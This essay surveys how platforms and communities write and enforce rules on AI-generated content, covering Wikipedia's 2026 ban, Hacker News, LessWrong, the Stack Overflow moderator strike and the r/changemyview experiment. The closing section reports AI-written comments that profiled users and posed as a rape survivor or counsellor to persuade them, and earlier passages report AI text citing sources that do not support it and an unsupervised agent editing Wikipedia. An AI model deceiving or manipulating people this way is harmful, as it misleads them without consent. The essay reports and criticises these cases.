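Gao and colleagues studied the rules of 40 platforms, taking 20 from an earlier study of moderation policies and 20 more from a ranking of the thousand most popular websites. They include Facebook, YouTube, Stack Overflow, Goodreads and several pornography sites. Two researchers kept 431 relevant passages from the scraped pages. The 13 platforms without stated rules on AI content included Bluesky, Tumblr, Goodreads and Substack, whose general rules still applied to AI posts.

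The researchers sorted what the other 27 had written into six approaches, and most platforms used several.

| Approach | Platforms | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Apply existing rules to AI content | 25 | Bans on scams, impersonation or sexual images made without consent extend to AI versions |
| Disclose or label | 18 | 14 have rules or recommendations for posters, and the other 4 only detect and label AI content themselves |
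| Teach users or give them controls | 17 | Guides to spotting AI content, or settings to see less of it |
| Control the platform's own AI tools | 14 | Limits on what the tools make and how users share it |
| Limit earnings | 6 | Medium, Pixiv and Reddit do not let people earn money from AI content |
| Restrict posting beyond existing rules | 5 | Stack Overflow and Yelp ban AI content across the site |

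Google paid for the study, employs one of its authors, and owns YouTube, one of the platforms studied. The researchers have published their dataset, so others can check the counts. Several companies have added labels or filters since data collection ended in June 2025.

Platforms' disclosure rules differed widely. OnlyFans and Pixabay required a label on all AI-generated content, while Behance and Flickr only encouraged disclosure. Facebook, Instagram, Threads, YouTube, TikTok and Vimeo generally required a label only for realistic material that could mislead a viewer. DeviantArt, Medium and Pixiv based their rules on how much of the work AI had done, because they were concerned with credit for human artists and writers. Pixiv would therefore have required a label on an AI-generated cartoon dragon, which YouTube would not, while an AI-retouched photo of a real riot might have needed one only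 on YouTube.

### How company rules differ from community rules

Two thirds of the companies had AI rules, compared with 1.2% of subreddits, but this doesn't mean that companies object to AI more. The 40 platforms are among the most popular on the internet and have staff to write policies, while the subreddit count includes thousands of tiny forums. Most of the company rules only apply existing bans, such as those on scams, to AI content. Five of the 40 platforms restricted AI content that broke no other rule and two banned it, whereas more than half of the AI rules on Reddit were unqualified bans.

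A subreddit can ban AI pictures with little inconvenience to anyone, since people who want to post them can use another subreddit. A company that banned them across its platform would lose users and the advertising they bring. Companies also have AI products to promote. Of the 40 platforms, 17 offered users AI tools, mostly for making posts, pictures or advertisements, and a company is unlikely to forbid what its own tools produce.

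The two sites with bans, Stack Overflow and Yelp, both generate AI material for their users, but they don't allow members to post AI content in place of their own knowledge or experience. Stack Overflow argues on its help page that people who want an answer from a chatbot may already have asked one. Its ban covers everything on the site except users' profiles.

Reddit has both company-wide and subreddit rules on AI content. According to the rules Gao and colleagues collected, the company forbids links to apps that make nude images of real people without their consent, bars AI content from earning money and requires labels on political advertisements that use AI. It leaves the rest to its subreddits. Lloyd favours this division, and told Stanley that platforms should not impose one AI policy on every community. But members have to learn a different rule in each subreddit, and as many as half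 of those rules are stated without a reason.

Company rules can be harder to find. Only Medium, Patreon, Stack Overflow and TikTok had a formal policy page for their main rules on AI content. The others spread them across terms of service, help pages and blog posts. A rule can't influence people who never see it, and influence may matter more than punishment when moderators can't reliably identify AI text. Stack Overflow tested this by showing some users a banner about its AI ban. Users flagged fewer posts as AI-generated, and the rate of answers did not change significantly. The banner may have persuaded people to write their own answers, although some may just have disguised the chatbot's text better.

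## How Wikipedia, Hacker News and LessWrong reached their rules

English Wikipedia, Hacker News and LessWrong debate their rules in public, and all three tightened them in March 2026. Wikipedia's editors banned AI-generated text from articles, with two exceptions. Hacker News, a forum for programmers and startup founders, banned AI-written and AI-edited comments without exceptions. LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, lets members publish AI text if they put it in a marked block.

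### Why Wikipedia took three years

Wikipedia's volunteers were used to automation well before ChatGPT. They have allowed bots since 2002, provided a person approves and supervises them. One early bot used census data to start most of the articles on American towns and counties, and another has used machine learning to spot vandalism since 2010. Some editors treated ChatGPT as one more tool. Within a week of its release, the editor Richard Knipel used it to draft an article called "Artwork title". Another editor tried it and got a decent overview of a subject, but the citations were invented.

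Proposals for a general Wikipedia rule on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, failed in October 2023 and again in January 2024. Editors were divided, and in 2023 many thought a ban "too harsh" because AI could save them time. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, editors and the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts the site, had preferred to avoid blanket rules because Wikipedia already relied on some automation and later AI tools might help.

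The problem also looked manageable. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, ran roughly 3,000 English articles created in August 2024 through AI detectors, which flagged about 5% of them. The researchers had set the detectors to flag no more than 1% of older articles, which people must have written. Mistakes at that rate could account for about a fifth of the flagged articles, but detectors also miss AI text, so the researchers treat their figure as a lower bound. Some flagged articles promoted businesses or political interests, while others covered harmless subjects and may have been written with only some help from AI. Miguel García, a former Wikimedia member from Spain, said in 2024 that the number of AI articles had peaked when ChatGPT came out and had since levelled off because volunteers were dealing with them.

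The first big dispute over AI on Wikipedia was about the Wikimedia Foundation's test of "Simple Article Summaries", short AI-written versions of articles, which began in June 2025. Editors called this a "ghastly idea" and a "PR hype stunt", and argued that a summary containing invented facts would make readers lose trust in the whole site. The Foundation halted the test the same month, though it said it was still interested in using generative AI. The companies that ban AI posts but offer their own AI tools don't face this kind of resistance, because their users have no comparable power to stop a feature.

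### From fast deletion to a ban

In August 2025, Wikipedia's editors agreed on their first rule for removing AI articles. It let administrators, volunteers who can delete pages, remove some AI-generated articles at once, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*. Normally, an article stays up for about a week while editors discuss whether to delete it. One editor who reviews new submissions said he was "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts".

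The rule covers pages with clear signs that nobody checked them before posting. The plainest sign is a chatbot's reply to its user left in the text, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". An administrator who sees that phrase doesn't have to guess who wrote the page. But anyone who deletes the phrase before posting escapes the rule. Ilyas Lebleu, who co-founded the volunteer group WikiProject AI Cleanup, called the rule a "band-aid" at the time.

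On 24 November 2025, Wikipedia editors adopted a guideline on writing articles. Under the guideline, LLMs "can be useful tools" but must not be used to generate new articles from scratch (Willison, 2025). This left a large gap, since editors could still paste AI paragraphs into existing articles. Many editors saw the guideline as a placeholder, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026).

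Lebleu told 404 Media that a more substantial version then failed to pass, although the editor who summed up the discussion found a consensus for better guidelines "in the spirit of this draft". A detailed rule on AI has to cover drafting, copyediting, translation and punishment, so an editor who dislikes one part may vote against the whole rule.

The version that passed on 20 March 2026 is under 200 words long. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using them "to generate or rewrite article content", on the grounds that their text often breaks the site's core content policies. There are two exceptions:

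- Editors may ask an LLM to suggest changes to their own writing and accept some of them after checking, as long as the model adds no content of its own.
- Editors may use an LLM to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia. Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles* explains that they must know the source language well enough to check the result.

The first exception covered "refinements" to an editor's writing on 22 March, but only "basic copyedits" by 27 March, when Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted the text. An editor could plausibly call a reworked paragraph a refinement, but not a basic copyedit. The exception also comes with a caution that an LLM may do more than the editor asked and change a sentence so that its source no longer supports it.

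Under the last paragraph, style alone isn't enough to justify sanctions against an editor, since some people naturally write like a chatbot. Reviewers should look at whether the text complies with the content policies and at what else the editor has written recently. Similarly, under the quick deletion rule, a high score from an AI detector isn't valid grounds for deleting a page.

404 Media reports the vote as 40 to 2, others report it as 44 to 2, and Adair writes only that more than 40 editors took part and that support was overwhelming. The exact count matters less than it would in an election, because Wikipedia's editors settle such questions by discussion, and someone who didn't take part then weighs the arguments and states the outcome. All the reports agree that hardly anyone objected, but a few dozen people are a tiny part of Wikipedia's community. The result is a guideline, though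 some reports called it a policy, so editors should generally follow it but may make exceptions.

Some editors wanted a stricter rule. David Lovett, who writes a newsletter about Wikipedia, told Adair that he liked the spirit of the rule but thought it should go further. Each language edition makes its own rules, and the Spanish edition has a stricter ban, without the English edition's exceptions for copyediting and translation.

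### What changed editors' minds

The best reason for the change is that editors found bad citations in AI-generated text. Wikipedia requires that readers be able to check its claims against published sources, and early chatbots often invented sources. These are fairly easy to catch because a search finds nothing. Newer models more often cite a real source that doesn't support the claim, which an editor can discover only by reading the source.

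*維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives an example from the clean-up group's page. An AI-written passage in the article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited a German document and a French one. Both existed, but neither was relevant, and the French one was about a different organism. Few readers would have looked up either. The report also summarises an interview with Lebleu in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, published on 21 October 2026. Lebleu said volunteers used to look mainly for stock phrases, and now also go through an editor's past changes and check whether each citation supports its claim. Another volunteer has built a tool to help check citations, but it makes mistakes.

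Wiki Education, an American charity that trains students and academics to edit Wikipedia, found the same fault in its own courses. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how the charity's staff ran 3,078 new articles through a detector, which flagged 178, or about 6%. The text in the flagged articles often failed verification, meaning that the cited source didn't contain the information. Participants in these courses have instruction and supervision that most new editors lack, so they are probably not the editors who do this most.

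Like Reddit, Wikipedia relies on volunteers to check content. Lebleu told 404 Media that more and more reports to administrators concerned LLMs and that editors "were being overwhelmed". A false sentence in an encyclopedia can stay there for years and be repeated in other people's work, whereas a wrong answer on Reddit drops out of view within days.

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, added to the clean-up work. In early March 2026 a suspected agent named TomWikiAssist wrote several Wikipedia articles and edited other pages before editors blocked it. "An AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day," Lebleu told Adair. This happened a couple of weeks before the vote and may have swayed some editors, but the clean-up work had been growing for months. Lebleu described the change of mood as "holdouts of cautious optimism turning to genuine worry".

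These reasons all concern accuracy and labour, and the guideline gives no other kind. Some editors also care that humans write the content. Barkeep49, who wrote an early essay predicting Wikipedia's difficulties with AI, told Adair that it is important to Wikipedians "that our content be written by humans", although he also thinks LLMs are useful.

Since the ban, the site has relied more on software to find AI text. Editors had already introduced a filter in December 2025 that logs possible AI text as people add it, and in September 2026 they added one for citations that may have come from a chatbot. Since 24 September, the English edition's editing page has also shown a warning to anyone who pastes in text carrying hidden data from a major chatbot. People can get around all of these checks by retyping the text, so the checks should work best on people who don't know about the rule or haven't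 thought about it.

In 2025 Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales suggested using AI to explain to new editors why reviewers had rejected their drafts, and to spot inconsistencies between articles. But he doesn't want it to edit articles directly. In June 2026 he told the news agency AFP that newer models make things up less, but that the problem was still "very, very bad" (Kitson (2026), in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

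### Hacker News writes down an old rule

Hacker News has a moderation team instead of a voting procedure. Its guidelines now contain two sentences on AI use: "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans." AIToolly (2026) dates the change to 11 March 2026, nine days before Wikipedia's ban.

In 2025 Hacker News's moderator, who posts as dang, wrote that the site had banned generated comments since long before ChatGPT, and linked to a comment he had made in August 2020. He was reluctant to add the ban to the guidelines because it arguably followed from them already, the area was still "pretty fuzzy", and members were handling the problem well. A count of written rules in 2025 would therefore have left out Hacker News's ban.

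By December 2025 members were less satisfied. One started a thread, *Should "I asked $AI, and it said" replies be forbidden*, about people who answer questions by pasting in a chatbot's response. The member came to the site for human conversation and found that long AI answers got in the way. Those replies already disclose the AI, so a label would not have helped, just as it would not have satisfied the r/explainlikeimfive moderator.

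A copy of the Hacker News thread about the March announcement, *Don't post generated/AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans*, submitted by usefulposter, shows 4,102 points and 1,582 comments. Points are members' votes for a submission, and some people probably voted to draw attention to the new rule without agreeing with it, but many of the comments supported it. The most fundamental argument was that writing a message used to take longer than reading it, so a reader could assume the writer had thought it worth the trouble. With a chatbot, reading takes longer than writing, and the reader can no longer assume this.

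*Opposing the Ban on AI-Generated/Edited Comments on HN* makes the main case against the rule. It argues that readers should judge a comment by its content, and that dismissing a good argument because AI helped write it is a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin. Like the members of r/WritingPrompts, the author compares AI to a spellchecker, and concludes that drawing the line at AI editing is arbitrary.

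Hacker News bans AI comments because members want to know what other people think, and a sound argument that nobody on the site holds doesn't tell them that. Readers also have to decide whether a comment is worth reading before they have read it, and the effort behind it was a useful clue. The point about the fallacy is correct, but it isn't an objection to the rule, because the ban doesn't depend on AI comments being false.

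The objection is stronger against the ban on editing. One member in the thread spent longer on AI-assisted writing than anyone would spend reading it, and revised the result heavily. Another described their own unedited thoughts as "weird and generally intractable" and thought it worse to make every reader decipher them. Neither was avoiding effort. Others replied that they would rather read the rambling version. A member who supervises doctoral students added that writing is part of thinking, and that an idea someone can't put into words is often vaguer than they thought. That is a good reason to write without AI, but not obviously a reason to forbid others from using it to fix their grammar. Someone who uses AI to correct their poor English breaks the rule as worded, though many of the Reddit moderators' objections wouldn't apply to them.

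A ban on both AI-written and AI-edited comments spares the moderators from having to decide how much of a comment AI wrote. It also gives members more to accuse each other of. One member complained that the site's real problem was people confidently calling human commenters bots. Another blamed the suspicion on obvious bots, whose numbers had jumped in the previous six months as AI agents became popular.

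### LessWrong and testimony

LessWrong's moderators began with a looser rule. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025) required members who used AI to help with writing to spend at least a minute on every 50 words (20 minutes for a 1,000-word post), include nothing they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and avoid "the stereotypical writing style of an AI assistant".

In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, from March 2026, the moderators admit that the last condition amounted to a ban, which they had enforced fairly consistently against new users and very inconsistently against established ones. Their new policy defines "LLM output" as text that a model wrote, even if a person edited it afterwards, and text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised. Members must put all of it in a block that names the model. The policy exempts light editing by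 AI, computer code, and facts and arguments that a member found with AI's help and then wrote up in their own words.

The moderators' reason comes from an essay called *LLM-generated text is not testimony*. People read a post to engage with the mind behind it, and they treat its sentences as a report of what the writer believes. Suppose a reader asks why the writer is so confident about a claim, and the writer admits that a model wrote the sentence and that they aren't confident in it. The post has then misinformed the reader about its author, even if the claim is true. The moderators distrust AI editing for the same reason, since it can add a qualifier or swap a word and change the meaning without the writer noticing. They don't commit to the essay's stronger claim that no mind lies behind AI text, because their reasoning only requires that any such mind isn't the author's.

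Neel Nanda, who researches the inner workings of AI models, raised a practical objection. He often dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini turn it into prose using samples of his earlier writing, and then edits the result. Read literally, the policy would have required him to label several of his popular posts as AI output, and he thought readers would take the label to mean the posts were slop. He would have preferred a tag with a range of options. A moderator answered that describing a post as half AI-written doesn't help a reader who wants to know which of its statements, such as "I was surprised by X", report something that happened to the author.

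Nanda then proposed that authors vouch for a piece as fully as if they had written it themselves. The moderator said he applied roughly this standard, but that people, including members with a high reputation on the site, were surprisingly bad at judging whether they met it. The moderators eventually accepted Nanda's method, because tidying up dictation is light editing, and his posts had scored zero on their detector.

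Another member's experience supports the moderators' doubts. After using a similar method with Claude to finish two thirds of a long series, this member reported that the results were no worse than their normal writing. Later they said that the transcripts were "basically useless" and that they were rewriting everything by hand. They blamed the model less than their own dictation, which hadn't been detailed enough. This is only one case, but the first report was sincere and wrong, which is the kind of error the moderators had described.

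Members also complained about the design. The block differs from ordinary text mainly in its typeface, and several people couldn't see where it ended. Some readers skip the blocks altogether, so they may miss something important the author put there. One moderator thought the blocks should look more like quotations, to signal that AI text isn't the main body of a post. He was more worried than his colleagues about the site's culture, and his main concern was that posting a statement implies it is worth other people's attention.

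Another objection is that the policy regulates the wrong thing. One member cared far more about whether a model had supplied the facts than whether it had supplied the words, yet the policy lets people publish a chatbot's findings without a label if they reword them. The moderators would presumably answer that people must at least understand a claim to put it in their own words. That may often be true, but the claim could still be wrong.

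The new policy came with stricter enforcement. Software that already rejected new members' posts if unlabelled text scored too high for AI now does the same for established members, and the moderators said they would lower the threshold. The detector ignores blocks marked as AI, which gives members a reason to label them. That reason is weaker for newcomers, since a first post made up mostly of AI blocks will probably be rejected. In a later addition to *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the moderators said that first-time users face a nearly complete ban on AI text. They also added a rule that lets people who aren't fluent in English write in their own language and have AI translate it word for word.

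### Sources to check and people to hear from

The three sites treat the same uses of AI quite differently.

| Where | Text that AI wrote | A person's text that AI edited | Translation by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | Prohibited | Basic copyedits only, after human review | From another Wikipedia, by someone who can check it |
| Hacker News comments | Prohibited | Prohibited | Not mentioned in the rule |
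| LessWrong posts | Allowed in a marked block | Light edits allowed, heavy ones in a block | Word for word, from the writer's own text |

Wikipedia's editors keep their own views out of articles, and a reader who doubts a sentence can look up the source. Who wrote the sentence shouldn't matter if the source supports it, so an editor may use AI to fix the grammar or translate an article that other volunteers have already written. The ban on generated text saves volunteers from having to check every citation in large numbers of plausible articles, which they don't have time to do.

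Posts on Hacker News and LessWrong often contain nothing that can be checked against a source. A Hacker News comment may only give someone's opinion of a new product, and its value depends on a person actually holding that opinion. LessWrong can allow AI text in a labeled block because the label separates it from what the author vouches for. Such a label would help Wikipedia little, because false statements would still be false and someone would still have to check the sources.

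By the time of Wiki Education's review, English Wikipedia also prohibited generative AI in talk page discussions, where editors argue about what an article should say. This rule is closer to Hacker News's. That fits the explanation above, because people on talk pages want to know what other editors think, as they do on Hacker News.

The difference also affects enforcement. Wikipedia's reviewers can remove a passage because its sources don't support it, without deciding who wrote it, so they can require more than a suspicious style before they punish anyone. LessWrong's moderators can't check a personal essay this way. They rely on a detector and on their own judgement of what counts as substantial editing, which they sum up as "We'll know it when we see it." An honest writer who sounds like a chatbot has a better defence on Wikipedia, where accurate citations count in their favour.

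Better models could remove the stated reason for Wikipedia's ban, and editors who want an encyclopedia written by humans would then have to argue for that directly. Hacker News's reason would still apply. LessWrong is somewhere in between, because the moderator who worried most about its culture said he might change his mind once AI writes better, but he didn't think it wrote well enough yet.

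## Who decides: the disputes at Stack Overflow and r/changemyview

Nobody overruled Wikipedia, Hacker News or LessWrong when they restricted AI text. But the company that owns Stack Overflow told its volunteer moderators to stop enforcing their ban almost entirely, and university researchers secretly broke r/changemyview's rules for four months.

### A ban written over a weekend

Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer site for programmers. It is the best known of the 173 such sites in the Stack Exchange network, which one company runs. Members who earn enough reputation points for good posts can edit other people's posts or vote to close and delete them. Members also elect a few unpaid moderators, who can suspend accounts.

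On 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT came out, the Stack Overflow moderators who happened to be around that weekend banned it. The site's *Policy* (2026) still includes their reasons. ChatGPT's answers were wrong too often, but they looked right and took almost no effort to produce, so people who couldn't or wouldn't check them posted thousands. Only readers who knew the subject well could identify the bad answers, and there were too few such readers. The moderators decided to act against users as well as posts, "even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable".

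That last condition punishes people even when their answers are correct, which sounds harsh, but an exception for correct answers would have required moderators to check every answer, and they didn't have time.

Stack Overflow's moderators called the ban temporary because they didn't think a few of them had the right to make a permanent rule for everyone. They consulted the company first, and wanted to give it and the members time to decide. Members then voted overwhelmingly in favour of the announcement, and the company let each site in the network choose its own AI policy.

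### The company's case

On 29 May 2023, Stack Exchange (2023) told moderators across the network in a private message to stop treating AI detectors as evidence and to stop suspending people for AI-generated content in general. Staff had run detectors on posts written before ChatGPT existed, and the detectors had flagged about a third of them.

Staff had also compared each country's share of AI suspensions with its share of activity on the sites. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions as their participation would predict, users in Bangladesh 2.7 times, users in India 1.75 times and users in the United States 0.6 times. The company said this was because detectors mistake the English of non-native speakers for a chatbot's. It also distrusted moderators' instincts because it believed people had learned what AI "sounds like" partly from bad detectors.

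From then on, moderators could act only if the author freely admitted to using AI. Text that revealed AI use, for instance by mentioning ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff date, counted as an admission. Moderators could still suspend someone for posting a flood of poor answers, as long as they gave quality as the reason.

Stack Overflow also worried about losing its frequent answerers. In a data post that June, the company reported that they were leaving at four times the rate they had before ChatGPT. It suspected that wrongful suspensions were driving legitimate users away.

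The evidence against detectors was strong enough to justify a ban on using them as proof, but the evidence against the moderators was much weaker. Several moderators said they had given up on detectors within weeks, so the detectors' error rates are weak evidence of how often moderators were wrong. The country figures are also hard to interpret, because using them as evidence against the moderators means assuming that people everywhere used ChatGPT equally. Someone who finds English difficult has more reason to ask a chatbot for help, so Pakistan's figure may partly reflect more use of AI there. A moderator of the network's Unix & Linux site wrote that staff couldn't point to any confirmed wrongful suspension.

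That defence is less convincing given how the company handled complaints. When a suspended user wrote to staff, staff normally upheld the moderator's decision without asking the reasons for it. This came out only in later negotiations and surprised the moderators, who had been sending users to staff believing that somebody would look into their cases. A user wrongly suspended for an answer they had written themselves would have had little chance of getting the mistake confirmed. Neither side knew how many users had been wrongly suspended.

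### The strike

Moderators and other members published an open letter on 5 June 2023 announcing that they would stop work. In the passage Gizmodo quotes, they accused the company of "a near-total prohibition on moderating AI-generated content". They expected invented facts and plagiarism to spread as a result.

They also objected to how the company had made the decision. It had published a shorter and milder version of the instruction on 30 May, and moderators were not allowed to tell members what the private version said. The policy overrode the decisions of sites that had already decided against AI answers, including Unix & Linux. After an earlier dispute, the company had also promised in writing to let moderators review new policies before they took effect.

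More than 120 of the network's 541 moderators eventually signed. According to a statement in Gizmodo's report, 11% of moderators, or about 60 people, had stopped some of their activities. This figure probably understates the effect, because the strikers included the volunteers behind SmokeDetector, a program that catches spam across the network. While it was switched off, members noticed much more spam.

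One Unix & Linux user opposed a strike, arguing that false accusations and bias were real dangers, that strikes hurt ordinary users most, and that moderators should let the company's approach fail by itself.

Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Didn't Start the Fire* that AI triggered the strike but was not its only cause. They analysed 2,070 messages from the network's policy forum and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. Trust had been falling since at least 2019, when the company dismissed a moderator, Monica Cellio, in a way many members thought unjust. Two days after the letter appeared, the chief executive pushed to end the data dump, a free public copy of everything on the sites. This gave members a new grievance, because many had contributed on the understanding that their answers would stay free for anyone to use.

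Wu and colleagues draw on the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that people unhappy with an organisation can leave or complain, and that loyalty inclines them to complain first. A threat to leave has little force unless there is somewhere to go. Some members moved to the rival sites Codidact and TopAnswers, but both had far fewer readers than Stack Overflow. A strike suited members because they could withdraw their work without giving up the site.

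### The settlement

Three elected strikers and three employees negotiated for several weeks on a private chat server that neither side controlled, and announced an agreement on 2 August. The agreement changed what moderators needed before they could act on suspected AI use.

| Period | Evidence needed | Usual penalty |
|---|---|---|
| From December 2022 | A moderator's belief that the user had used AI | Suspension, at one stage for 30 days on a first offence |
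| From 29 May 2023 | The author's own admission | None for AI use as such, apart from admitted cases |
| From August 2023 | One strong sign of AI, or several weak ones | A warning, then longer and longer suspensions |

A strong sign is something that almost never occurs in human writing. The company was more willing to publish the list of signs, but the moderators asked it to keep the list secret so that people couldn't use it to avoid being caught. Because the list is secret, an accused user can't argue that the signs don't fit.

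Both sides gave something up. Moderators could enforce the ban again, and Stack Exchange withdrew the May policy with a personal apology to those who had felt accused of racism. But if staff asked, moderators had to be able to name the signs they had relied on, and new signs needed the company's approval. Staff agreed to question moderators when users complained. The company's concern about wrongful suspensions led to a better appeals process, which it could have proposed in May without stopping enforcement.

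The rest of the agreement limited the company's power. The company promised to give moderators at least seven business days to comment on any binding network-wide policy, and not to order action against ordinary users without a public policy to support it. It also committed to keeping the data dumps free. For the first time, moderators would be able to find the company in breach of its agreement with them, though the provisional threshold was high, requiring at least a fifth of all moderators to vote and 90% of those voting to agree. The penalty would be a retraction and a public apology.

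In a poll on the strikers' chat server, moderators voted 50 to 0 to end the strike, but some disputes continued. Pang and colleagues mention another protest in 2024, over a partnership that gave OpenAI access to members' posts. They also mention users who said that moderators had wrongly deleted their answers as AI-generated.

### What ChatGPT and the ban did to the site

While the two sides argued about who could remove AI answers, people were asking fewer questions on Stack Overflow. Pang and colleagues report 108,563 new questions in November 2022 and 25,566 in December 2024, a fall of 76.5%. The total for July 2026 was 1,304, according to Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026).

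The decline began before ChatGPT. Monthly questions peaked at about 207,000 in March 2014 and had nearly halved by the time ChatGPT launched. Huxiu partly blames strict moderation, which led to nearly half of new users' questions being closed or downvoted. To estimate ChatGPT's own effect, researchers need to know what would have happened without it.

Burtch and colleagues (2023) compared Stack Overflow with Reddit communities for software developers. As Pang and colleagues summarise the results, daily visits to Stack Overflow fell by 12% after ChatGPT's release and questions fell by more than 10%, while the similar Reddit communities did not shrink. The researchers think this is because people go to Reddit partly to socialise, while a chatbot can replace much of what they want from Stack Overflow. This fits moderators' claims that human contact is what their communities offer. But the comparison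 covers only the first months of ChatGPT, when AI tools for developers were much weaker than they are now.

Lloyd and colleagues note that other researchers found the remaining questions became more complex, which makes sense if people take their easy questions to a chatbot. In its 2026 survey of developers, Stack Overflow found that 64% visited the site less often for simple questions, and it says developers report asking more advanced ones (Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the announcement). Harder questions do little to make up for there being only about 40 questions a day.

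Researchers disagree about who is leaving. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports on a study of 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months, which found that those with the highest reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes nearly the opposite result from seven Stack Exchange sites. On the sites whose questions AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by close to half, while committed regulars hardly changed. The two studies covered different people and may have defined regulars differently. Both results are bad for the network in the long run, since the newcomers would have become its future experts.

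The effect of the ban is harder to isolate. *Unraveling the Impact* compares the wording of posts and the votes they received on Stack Overflow and Reddit before and after the ban, and finds that Stack Overflow's answers changed. Lloyd and colleagues cite research finding that banning generative AI on Stack Exchange reduced the volume and quality of questions and answers. The moderators wanted fewer answers, but a fall in quality would be a serious argument against the ban, which was meant to protect quality.

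The comparison with Reddit uses difference-in-differences, which estimates the ban's effect by subtracting the change on Reddit from the change on Stack Overflow. This works only if the two sites would have changed by the same amount without the ban. But ChatGPT came out five days before the ban, and Burtch and his co-authors found that it hurt Stack Overflow and not similar Reddit communities, so some of the ban's apparent effect may be the effect of ChatGPT. Votes and wording are also weak measures of whether an answer is correct, which is what the moderators cared about.

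Stack Overflow's moderators were protecting the site from bad AI answers, and the company was protecting contributors from false accusations of using AI. Most people with questions were going elsewhere, and neither the ban nor the company's attempt to soften it seems to have made much difference to that decline.

### The ban today

The ban is still in force and is no longer called temporary. The 29 July 2026 version of the policy also forbids members from asking a chatbot to reword their own answers. Moderators will probably delete AI content and remove any reputation it earned, and may warn the poster or suspend repeat offenders, according to Stack Overflow's *What is this site’s policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence*.

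The rule applies to members but not to the company. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* describes the company's trials of AI-generated answers, even though the site's help page tells members that such answers are unsuitable. Members have pointed out the contradiction. In 2026 the company also launched a test version of Stack Overflow for Agents, a separate service on which AI agents share solutions with each other. The strikers won the right to enforce a rule about what people post and to comment on new policies, but not a say over what the company builds.

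### The experiment on r/changemyview

Stack Overflow's volunteers knew who was overruling them, but the moderators of r/changemyview didn't learn that anyone had broken their rules until the experiment was over.

r/changemyview has nearly four million members, who award a "delta" to comments that change their minds about something they posted. Its rules barred bots and required users to disclose AI-written comments. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran accounts that replied to posts with undisclosed AI-written comments. They wanted to test how persuasive language models are in real arguments with people who don't know they are in a study.

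The researchers assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of reply. A model wrote generic replies from the post alone. For personalised replies, it also had a guess at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the poster's history on Reddit. A third model, trained on comments that had won deltas in the past, wrote replies in the community's own style. The researchers' draft paper reports these results:

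| Kind of comment | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% |
| Generic | 17% |
| In the community's style | 9% |
| Human comments, for comparison | 3% |

In all, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas. That is about 8%, lower than the rate for any of the three kinds, so the researchers must have calculated those rates from a smaller set of comments. The human figure is an average that includes people who put little effort into their replies. The researchers never published the full study, so outsiders can't check how much these choices affected the comparison. Still, the AI comments clearly did well. According to the draft, no member said they suspected AI had written them.

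Some of the comments were persuasive partly because the accounts posting them lied about who they were, posing as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement, among others. Such claims are hard to dispute, and other members would think it rude to ask for proof. GPT-4 had invented similar experiences in the opioid recovery study, but no member read those answers.

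### The complaint and the replies

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it ended. The moderators complained to the university and told the subreddit's members about the experiment on 26 April. They objected that the researchers had profiled and manipulated people without their consent, and had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the ethics committee. They asked the university to prevent publication, apologise publicly, and require its researchers to get moderators' permission in future. They also argued that the experiment was unnecessary because OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness with material from the same subreddit without experimenting on its members.

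The researchers apologised for breaking the rule but defended the study. They argued that the subject's importance justified it, that telling members would have made the test impossible, and that a researcher had checked every comment for harm before it went up. The argument for secrecy is fair, since people behave differently when they know they are talking to a machine. But it doesn't justify the profiling, which raised the success rate by only one percentage point over generic comments.

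The university's ethics committee had warned the researchers beforehand that the project was unusually difficult. It advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the complaint, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It also replied that the risks had been small and that blocking publication would be disproportionate.

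Reddit was far less forgiving. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment morally and legally wrong and said the company had banned the accounts and was sending formal legal demands to the university and the researchers. Within days the researchers decided not to publish, and the university said it would review such studies more strictly.

### What the members were objecting to

Members had awarded deltas to the comments before they knew where the comments came from, so their anger can't have been about poor writing or weak arguments. Stack Overflow's moderators, by contrast, banned AI answers mainly because so many were wrong.

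Most of the moderators' complaint was about deception, and it would have applied almost unchanged if the university had paid students to invent the same life stories. Labeling the comments as AI-generated would have dealt with much of it. The moderators seem to have thought so too, since the subreddit's rule allowed AI text if the commenter disclosed it. In 2023, one of them had been willing to accept a post that ChatGPT had polished.

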